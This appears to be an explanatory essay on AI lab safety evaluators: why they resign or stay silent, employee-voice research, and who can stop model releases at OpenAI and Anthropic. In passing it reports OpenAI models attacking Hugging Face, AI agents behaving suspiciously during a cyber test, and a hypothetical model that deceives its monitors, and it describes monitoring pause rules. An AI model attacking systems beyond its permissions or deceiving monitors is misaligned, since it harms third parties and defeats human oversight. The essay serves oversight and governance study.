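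Offers from rival labs make leaving easier. According to Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the reverse of Leike's route. Such a move is as much a loss to the team left behind as any other departure, but it may be neutral or even a gain for safety across the industry if the new employer gives the person more compute and takes their advice more seriously.

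Evaluators can now also leave a lab and continue their work at an outside organisation or in government. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He argued that there will be no political will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes that Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. With jobs like these available, a worried evaluator gives up less by resigning, although she still loses her view of the company's internal work.

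### The argument over staying

Fear of the technology is far too common among people who stay to explain why a few leave. Benton's manager at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and has said publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Benton shares this fear and left, while Hubinger stayed. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and also stayed, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

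The disagreement is largely about where a worried person can do the most good. The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. This assumes that the company would fill the post and that the replacement would be worse at it. Both assumptions are more plausible for evaluators than for the people who build the models. If a researcher who makes models more capable resigns, the company may slow down a little, which is what she wants. Losing a good evaluator may not slow the company at all, and it may miss more problems.

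Access is another reason to stay. NDTV describes a common industry view that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe from a distance, just as nobody can fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Carlsmith says labs are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, including setting good testing standards, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person could be right to work on safety at a company that does more harm than good, if their own contribution is good enough.

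80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, urges lab employees to use their influence now because it may soon disappear. It reports that OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is more cautious about joining a lab and describes the impact of such jobs as hard to assess.

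The problem with staying because somebody worse might take over is that the same argument applies equally well at every lab. Alberto describes an industry in which each new company was founded to stop an untrustworthy rival from winning. If careful people everywhere stay for this reason, every lab keeps them and the race continues. Benton says many of his former colleagues feel trapped in this way, afraid both of stopping and of taking part in enormous harm.

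Another objection is that working at a lab changes people. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the test for a lab is whether it can notice that its efforts are failing and stop. According to the essay, every major lab fails this test, and people who join one will probably fail it too. This seems too strong about noticing, since Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their field lacks reliable methods while working for a company about to sell shares. But they have not stopped, which the test also requires.

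Carlsmith takes this danger seriously, along with the risk that his presence makes the company look more trustworthy than it is. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI, which could encourage groupthink and make some of them reluctant to criticise it. Before joining, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need approval only for writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Such an agreement would help an evaluator less, because her most valuable knowledge is about her work at the company.

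He also decided in advance that if the job stops him from doing the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Setting such a condition is a sensible precaution against the slow accommodation that Hirschman saw in the Johnson administration. An evaluator might choose a condition that is easier to observe, such as the release of a model that had failed a blocking test. The condition helps only if she would leave when it was met, and by then she may have $5 million in unvested shares, which could make leaving harder.

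### How far can stated reasons be trusted?

*Validity of Exit Interviews* (Lefkowitz and Katz, 1969) compared the reasons people gave when they left ordinary jobs with their answers to a later questionnaire, and the two often disagreed. Departing employees may want a good reference or want to avoid hurting a manager. Public letters have a larger audience and a different bias, because people seldom write publicly about a quarrel with their boss, exhaustion or a better salary.

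The most believable explanations are those that other evidence supports. Robinson had expressed his doubts in public a month before he resigned, so he did not invent them afterwards to justify himself. The report about the missing compute supports Leike's complaint, as does his decision to continue the same kind of work elsewhere. Hitzig resigned as ChatGPT began showing advertisements, so her account of the trigger is plausible, but the timing does not show how close she already was to leaving.

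Publicity alone is a poor reason to distrust someone who speaks out. Robinson hired a public-relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention he expected, and said that the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech reports that some critics have accused people who resign publicly of joining a coordinated campaign for government intervention, and that those people deny it. Hiring a firm shows that he planned how to deliver his message, which someone with a true and important message would have good reason to do.

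Companies' replies should be read with at least as much caution. OpenAI gave several news organisations the same sentence about not letting its models get ahead of its safeguards, and a stock reply like that is unlikely to address one employee's complaint. The company also knows things about a departure that it may be unable to discuss, such as a poor performance review or a dispute over a promotion.

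People who leave can be honest and still be wrong about why they left. An evaluator may believe she left because launches were too rushed, even though colleagues who thought the same stayed. The difference may have been a vesting date or a recruiting call from METR. Finding out would require asking the same questions of people who stayed, preferably before anyone knew who was going to leave.

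## Why do people who see a problem keep quiet?

An evaluator who stays at a lab may still keep her concerns to herself. Silence here means knowingly withholding a concern. It leaves no record, so most of what researchers know about it comes from asking people what concerns they had withheld.

### Forty interviews

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up at their current employer.

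The most common subject people kept quiet about was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with how the organisation worked, at 35%. One man at a non-profit said staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research. An evaluator who said a colleague's test was unsound would be raising both subjects.

When the researchers asked for reasons, 30% mentioned fear of being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% mentioned fear of damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. The order of these reasons is uncertain because only three more people mentioned the first than the last.

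The researchers argue that being labelled difficult harms an employee because colleagues then leave her out of discussions and cooperate less. Her work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. Evaluators seem vulnerable to this because they depend on other teams for access to the model and for explanations of how it was trained. Colleagues could exclude an evaluator this way without anyone deciding to retaliate.

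Silence also seems to spread. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that co-workers knew about the same problem and weren't raising it either. Some had learned to be careful from their own experience and others from a colleague's. The interviewers asked for examples of silence, so the study is better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do.

### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become a feature of a whole organisation. In their theory, employees compare experiences and come to share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it changes nothing. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their argument, cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

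The two beliefs need different remedies, because a company can protect everyone who objects and still ignore them all. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled 162 papers to find out how each belief relates to speaking up and to staying silent. Over many issues, the correlation between how much people spoke up and how much they withheld was only −0.15. The number of objections an evaluator has raised therefore barely predicts how many she has kept to herself.

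The researchers explain this with two systems of motivation, one for pursuing something good and one for avoiding harm. Speaking up belongs to the first, so it should depend mainly on whether people expect to have an effect. Silence belongs to the second, so it should depend mainly on whether they feel safe. The pooled data fit this well. The percentages below are shares of the variation the predictors explained, not of all the variation between people.

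| | Belief that speaking has an effect | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

A six-month study that surveyed the same people repeatedly showed the same pattern. The beliefs predicted later behaviour, but behaviour did not predict later beliefs, which makes it more plausible that the beliefs are a cause. If the result holds at AI labs, leaders who visibly act on test results will hear about more of them, but may still not hear the concerns that feel dangerous to raise. For example, an evaluator could report a dozen faulty tests in a month and never mention that she thinks the launch is premature.

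People who withhold concerns also tend to be more burnt out. In the same pooled data, burnout was much more closely related to silence than to speaking up. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a review of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less speaking up. This doesn't establish that silence wears people out, because burnt-out people may have less energy to object.

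There is also some evidence that whether people speak up is related to whether they leave. Hirschman expected the possibility of exit to make voice more effective, but a person who has decided to leave may stop speaking up. *Quitting before leaving* found that intention to leave was related to how much 499 restaurant managers spoke up, and treated that intention as a form of detachment that begins before the resignation. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, followed 136 restaurants and found that the relationship between speaking up and staff turnover depended on whether managers seemed able and willing to change things. A lab that invites objections but doesn't act on them could lose people faster than one that never invites them.

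### Teams and their leaders

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Amy Edmondson became interested in it while studying how hospital teams handled medication errors. A nurse on one team said that nobody was afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse on another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

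*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an American office furniture maker, asking whether colleagues held mistakes against people and whether it was safe to take a risk. Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. The correlation was 0.80, but the same people answered both sets of questions, which tends to inflate correlations. When managers outside the team rated its learning behaviour, the correlation was 0.60.

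Edmondson also measured whether members believed their team could achieve what it set out to do. This belief added almost nothing to psychological safety in explaining the teams' own reports of learning, though it still mattered in the outside managers' ratings. It is a poor measure of the kind of futility that concerns evaluators, because a team can be confident in its own tests and still doubt that the leadership will read them.

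Differences between teams at the same company accounted for about 39% of the variation in people's answers on safety. A statement about "the culture" at OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore be true of one evaluation team but not another.

Managers' behaviour explains some of the difference in how much staff speak up, but perhaps not much. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 crew members at an American restaurant chain and followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Staff spoke up more when they saw their manager as open to ideas, largely because they felt safer. But leaders' behaviour explained only an extra 6% of the variation in the first study, and 2% in the second after controlling for how much people had spoken up before. Detert and Burris distinguish managers who welcome suggestions from those who only say they do.

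Leaders above the immediate boss also affect whether people speak up. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Trevino (2010) drew on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational to examine the influence of both immediate bosses and more senior leaders. An evaluator might trust her manager completely and still soften a report she knows the chief executive will read.

MacMillan et al. (2020) found, contrary to their expectation, that employees who got on well with their leader passed on less information about threats. Perhaps people dislike spoiling a friendly relationship with bad news. Senior employees and those strongly focused on preventing losses were more likely to give warnings a high priority.

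Fear of speaking up is sometimes justified. In Ethan Burris's research on 281 restaurant managers, summarised in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, supervisors tended to rate people who challenged accepted practices as worse performers than people who supported those practices. Supervisors could have given these lower ratings without intending to punish anyone.

### Rules nobody states

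People often keep quiet about things that seem harmless to say. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed more than 230 employees of a large high-tech multinational and were surprised, according to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, that people withheld ideas for improving a work process as well as bad news. The interviews became the first of four studies in Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). The second surveyed other people to see whether they shared the interviewees' beliefs, and the last two developed questionnaires to measure those beliefs.

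The beliefs work as rules that people take for granted. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five that Detert and Edmondson measured:

- The boss probably identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
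- Speaking up damages careers.

These rules helped explain silence even after the researchers accounted for other known causes. Employees may carry the rules from one job to another, so they might keep quiet even at a new employer where speaking up is perfectly safe. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, found weaker results when supervisors, rather than the employees themselves, reported how much employees spoke up, so the rules may predict people's descriptions of themselves better than their behavior.

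The rule that you need solid data before speaking up is probably the most troublesome one for evaluators, because it resembles good scientific practice. A careful tester wants to rerun an odd result before alarming anyone. But early evidence of a dangerous ability is often just a few strange transcripts, and by the time she has enough to convince a sceptic, the model may already be on sale.

### A week before launch

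Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to keep quiet to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a person should speak up if

p × V > q × C,

where *p* is the chance that speaking changes the decision, *V* is what the change is worth to her, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is what retaliation would cost her. Futility means a low *p*, while fear means a high *q* or a high *C*.

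A hypothetical evaluator discovers, a week before launch, that the test behind an important safety claim is flawed. Fixing the test would take a month. She has $5 million in unvested shares, which she would lose if the company fired her. She would give up $500,000 of her own money to get the launch delayed. The odds in the table are invented, and only the comparisons between rows matter.

| Situation | p × V | q × C | Result |
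|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for a delay one week before launch | 10% × $500,000 = $50,000 | 2% × $5 million = $100,000 | Silence |
| She finds the flaw six weeks before launch | 30% × $500,000 = $150,000 | 2% × $5 million = $100,000 | Speaks |
| Her unvested shares are worth only $500,000 | 10% × $500,000 = $50,000 | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | Speaks |
| She asks only for a caveat in the system card | 50% × $100,000 = $50,000 | 0.5% × $5 million = $25,000 | Speaks |

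In the first row, a 2% chance of losing her job is enough to keep her quiet. Doubling her chance of success or halving the risk would only make her indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Finding the flaw earlier works better than either, because a delay is easier to get before the company has announced a date. In the last row she speaks, but asks for less than she thinks is necessary. Managers would hear a suggestion about wording and might never learn that she wanted to stop the launch.

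The table includes only the risk of being fired, which most of Milliken's interviewees were not thinking about. Suppose asking for a caveat also carries a 20% chance that colleagues will start to see her as difficult, and she would pay $200,000 to avoid that. This adds $40,000 to the expected cost, raising it from $25,000 to $65,000, so she keeps quiet after all. The penalty is mild, but it matters more than the risk of firing because it is 40 times as likely.

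An evaluator may also have less reason to object when her colleagues know about the problem. Suppose four of them have noticed the same flaw, each has an even chance of raising it, and one objection would achieve as much as five. Her objection makes a difference only if all four stay silent, which has a probability of 1 in 16, so her 10% chance of changing the decision falls to about 0.6%. If everyone reasons like this, nobody speaks. If the five go to the leadership together, they are more persuasive, and the company would find it awkward to fire them all in launch week.

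*V* is the hardest quantity to estimate. An evaluator who thought a delay would probably save a life, and who valued a stranger's life at $10 million, would have an expected benefit of about $1 million in the first row, so she ought to speak up without much hesitation. People who care about the public but say nothing may have given up hope of being heard. They may also overestimate the danger because, as Milliken and colleagues point out, frightened people remember frightening examples more easily. Or they may be following one of Detert and Edmondson's rules without calculating at all.

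Evaluators may also keep quiet for a respectable reason that the simple inequality leaves out. An evaluator who objects to one launch and turns out to be wrong will be less persuasive at the next, when the danger may be greater. Saving her credibility can be sensible if she eventually uses it, but the same reasoning applies before every launch, so she could keep putting off her objection indefinitely.

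### People whose job is to object

One way to avoid these drawbacks is to make objecting somebody's job. Groups have long done this by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of her own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having someone who sincerely disagrees.

In the experiment she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. In some groups, a third person favoured a high award. Participants believed either that she meant it or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. The computer supplied the same arguments in both versions. Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case.

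Sincere dissent led people to consider more sides of the question, while a devil's advocate led them mostly to produce more reasons for the view they already held. In a later experiment, Nemeth varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. She measured the number and quality of the solutions they proposed, and those who faced a sincere dissenter again did better.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the choice they already prefer. A group member who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

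In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. A sincere opponent might be persuaded, and might also be right, so colleagues have to think about what that person believes.

Evaluators have something in common with both the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter in Nemeth's experiments. The company hires them to look for problems, but they usually mean what they say. Much of what they contribute doesn't depend on sincerity. If a red teamer's prompt gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the prompt works whatever she thinks about the launch. The experiments matter more for arguments about what a result means, such as whether a test was too easy or a threshold too high. In those arguments, executives may treat a sincere objection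 as just part of the evaluator's job, as the Johnson administration did with its official doubters.

An evaluator is easier to take seriously if she has approved most releases. Suppose one launch in ten has a serious problem, and she objects to every such launch. If she also objects to nine out of ten sound launches, there is only an 11% chance that a launch she objects to has a serious problem. If she objects to just one in ten sound launches, the chance is 53%. But wanting to keep that credibility gives her another reason to stay quiet.

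Nemeth sees some value in a more demanding exercise. She describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Behavioral Scientist quotes her calling this "a clone of authentic dissent". A lab could ask for such a memo before a release decision, and a nervous evaluator could put her real doubts in it without volunteering as the dissenter. But the experiments measured thoughts, solutions and searches for information in temporary groups. It is still unknown whether sincere dissent leads to better release decisions.

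### From restaurants to AI labs

Researchers who study employee voice usually look at information that employees could withhold. An evaluator has to report her test scores, so an ordinary bad result should reach her manager even if she is timid. The research applies better to concerns that her job description doesn't clearly require her to raise, such as that the test was badly designed, the summary is too favourable or the leadership is about to make a mistake.

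Detert and Burris thought their modest results might be close to the minimum because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to another restaurant. They thought a manager's openness could matter more where people are tied to one employer. Offers from rival labs should make evaluators bolder, but unvested shares and access to unreleased models should make them more cautious.

High pay and education may do little to make people speak up. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) found no statistical differences in withholding by gender, education or income among 439 full-time employees. Feeling powerless may matter more. NYU Stern reports that Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan linked this feeling to silence in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. Evaluators have plenty of expertise, but others usually make the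 release decision.

The comparison with hospitals has a different weakness. A nurse who sees the wrong dose can check the chart, and a doctor can often confirm the error within minutes. An evaluator may be worried about something that has never happened, in a system that nobody fully understands, and it could still be unclear months after the launch whether she was right. That uncertainty probably makes it easier for others to dismiss her concern and for her to talk herself out of it.

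### What lab staff say about the channels

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post urging the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than firing, which is close to what Milliken's interviewees feared 20 years earlier. People willing to talk to a campaign group may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do, so these interviews can't be used to estimate how common such views are among staff.

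AIWI, which supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, has set up an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. No Chinese lab is included. AIWI tries to keep out impostors without asking for names by reaching participants through trusted routes, asking questions that only insiders would find easy, and checking how people move through the form. The most frightened employees may still decline to answer, which would make the channels for raising concerns look more trusted than they are.

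The companies' own descriptions are more reassuring. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced an "Integrity Line" that lets employees raise concerns anonymously by phone or online at any hour. Anonymity protects an evaluator less than most employees, because only three or four people may have seen the result she is reporting. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). This protection contradicts the unspoken rule about solid data, but it only helps employees who have heard of it.

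People who see a problem may keep quiet because they haven't been trained to report it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies a zero for regular training in how to report concerns and handle reports. A company might train its staff without publishing the fact, so a zero doesn't prove that it offers no training. Still, the scores are consistent with the insiders' accounts of not knowing the procedures.

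Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how often people use their internal reporting channels and what happens to the reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Data on outcomes would help employees judge whether reporting is futile. The number of reports would be harder to interpret, because a low number could mean that there was little to report or that people were afraid to report it. To find out which, a company would also have to survey its evaluators anonymously after each launch, asking whether they had kept a concern to themselves.

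## Who can stop a release, and where should evaluators sit?

An evaluator who decides to speak up still has to reach someone with the power to act. At OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluators can recommend delaying a release, but executives or directors have to order the delay.

### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile their test results into a report on the model's abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, uses the report to judge whether those abilities have reached a dangerous level. If they have, the group studies a second report, on the safeguards, then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

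The group depends heavily on the executives it advises. They appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's word, cannot "filibuster". The group also commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it safely can. This sensibly guards against needless delay, but it makes it harder for a member to recommend another two months of testing for a model they think needs it.

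OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework, so outsiders can't tell how many of them test models and how many build or sell them. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists her among people who had recently left the company by August 2026.

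The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and the company's heads of preparedness, alignment science and security, CIO Dive reported. That September, OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee became more independent when Altman left it, but it also lost the managers closest to the testing. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the committee on test results, so the directors learn about a model largely from people who work for Altman.

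The committee became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* explains that the committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and can halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter is not on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year the foundation must have a second director who is not on the company's board.

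Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, welcomes this but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. It is therefore unclear whether an evaluator's warning prompted either delay.

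The group also doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company this busy, and found no public sign that they have their own staff. In September it complained that OpenAI had not yet named the second independent director. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating models for the US government. He is better equipped than most directors to spot a weak test, provided he sees the details.

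Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether to release a model. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring two people to agree is a real constraint, but the officer, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder and the chief science officer, not an evaluator.

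Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small body whose members have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, quotes the company's plan for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust gained a larger role in releases when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what rival models already pose. This check is well placed, because in a close race a company could use the marginal-risk argument to defend almost any launch.

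In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and a say in who carries out those reviews. These powers should help the trustees find out what evaluators know, but they don't let the trustees stop an ordinary launch.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group, using staff reports | Staff, through reports on abilities and safeguards (2025 version) |
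| Who decides? | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) |
| Who can overrule or block? | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board and the trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk (2026 version) |
| Who is told? | The committee, through briefings from company leaders; employees can request a summary | The trust, through regular briefings (2026 version) |

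The other large American labs have also left these decisions to senior people. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had internal councils approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers. None of these arrangements gave evaluators a veto. Companies revise such documents often, and Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, so the older texts are only a rough guide to who decides now.

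### Would a veto help?

Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can only advise on releases. OpenAI lets any employee request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An evaluator could use this summary to check whether a caveat she raised reached the people making the decision, but if the summary omits it, she won't know whether the full report did too.

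Giving every evaluator a veto would block many sound launches. Suppose each of five evaluators wrongly objects to 5% of sound launches, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection were enough to block a launch, the group would block about 23% of sound launches (1 − 0.95⁵). Requiring two objections would reduce that to about 2%, but would let through a danger that only one specialist understood.

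A veto's effectiveness also depends on who appoints the person holding it. If executives could replace her after a year, she might save it for an emergency and then find it hard to declare one. OpenAI's board committee is more independent because the chief executive does not choose its members, but it knows much less about the model.

Another option is a rule that stops work automatically. OpenAI's blocking alignment tests already do this before staff can use a new model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for training and testing, which the company added after its models attacked Hugging Face. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause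 the activity.

This rule might have changed what happened on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious behaviour by AI agents to a cybersecurity test. According to Not For Private Gain, they advised that stopping the test "was not required". Under the new rule, anyone who wanted the test to continue would have had to prove that it should, so a nervous employee would not have had to persuade others to stop it. However, the rule applies to work inside the company, not to the decision to release a finished model.

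Even a rule that seems automatic needs someone to interpret it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but let some work on Astra continue under stricter security requirements.

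Not For Private Gain says OpenAI improvised these requirements while already facing the problem, although the company had promised to update the framework before any model became this capable. The criticism seems fair, because safeguards are easier to set honestly before a company has a valuable model that needs them. OpenAI could argue that the requirements were the safeguards the rule called for. In August, it promised to revise the framework.

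A second document makes it less clear which promises are binding. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this newer framework, but also finds it weaker than the older one. For example, OpenAI now says that it "may" seek outside input, and no longer has the Safety Advisory Group determine whether safeguards are sufficient. For details of who decides on deployment, the company refers readers to the older framework. An evaluator who believes that executives have bypassed the group might therefore struggle to tell whether the executives have broken a legal commitment or only a voluntary one.

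### OpenAI's changing safety teams

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, assigned a Preparedness team to test models for severe risks and report to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI closed several other safety teams over the next two and a half years. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness that October. In early 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone, and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

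None of the three closed teams existed mainly to test models before release, though critics often list the closures together. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Covering his testimony, Lopatto and Field (2026) wrote that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. That is far more than the 30 Kokotajlo remembered, because it includes people who build guardrails, investigate misuse and write the rules for how models should behave.

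The reorganisation of July 2026, which put the safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, affected evaluators more directly. They lost Heidecke, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. Safety and research may therefore have been partly integrated before the reorganisation, which makes it harder to compare the periods before and after it.

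The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the team's work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

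OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI's arrangement still amounts to a team, but The Next Web observes that they describe much the same arrangement.

Who puts the findings together matters more than the name. Suppose one group finds that a model is slightly below the danger level in hacking, and another finds that it has become good at hiding its intentions. Each result might look tolerable on its own, but a capable hacker that deceives its monitors is more dangerous than someone reading either report alone would conclude. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could make that connection, but they would be handling everything else at the same time. A single team working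 on both problems might notice sooner.

Frequent reorganisation causes problems whichever structure is better. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's reshuffles had frustrated staff, and Ali and colleagues heard the same complaint from AI ethics workers. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had made a similar change, breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of its members into generative AI.

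### The case for integration

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July changes by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, Engadget reported. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains, a team that first sees a model near the end of its development can find problems, but only after developers have made many of the choices that caused them. An evaluator who hears about a risky training method early can suggest another one, instead of only being able to ask for a delay months later.

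Builders may also pay more attention to someone they work with every day. The Next Web suggests that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten.

This argument assumes that developers can prevent the important problems early. Some dangers, such as Astra's skill at attacking browsers, may appear only when the model is nearly finished, and attending the planning meetings would then have helped the evaluator little. The argument also assumes that the evaluator will remain willing to disappoint her colleagues. MacMillan and her co-authors found that people on good terms with their leader passed on less information about threats, which is a reason to doubt this.

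The case for integration would look much weaker if evaluators attended more planning meetings but the plans stayed the same. A fall in internal objections would be harder to interpret, because developers might be fixing problems before anyone needed to object. But if outside testers kept finding as many serious faults as before, it would be more likely that insiders had stopped looking as hard or speaking as freely.

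### The case for separation

People who have spent a year building a model want to see it released. They can judge it too kindly without being dishonest, because the evidence can often be read in more than one way. Astra's score on the laboratory-knowledge test, for example, depended on how the evaluators counted its refusals. A researcher whose promotion depends on the launch might find the lower score more convincing without noticing why.

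Evaluators on a separate team report to a manager whose success doesn't depend on meeting the launch date. A separate team also makes responsibility clearer, because regulators, reporters and the company's staff know whom to ask when something goes wrong. Tom's Guide describes such a team as a counterweight to the people whose job is to make models smarter and faster.

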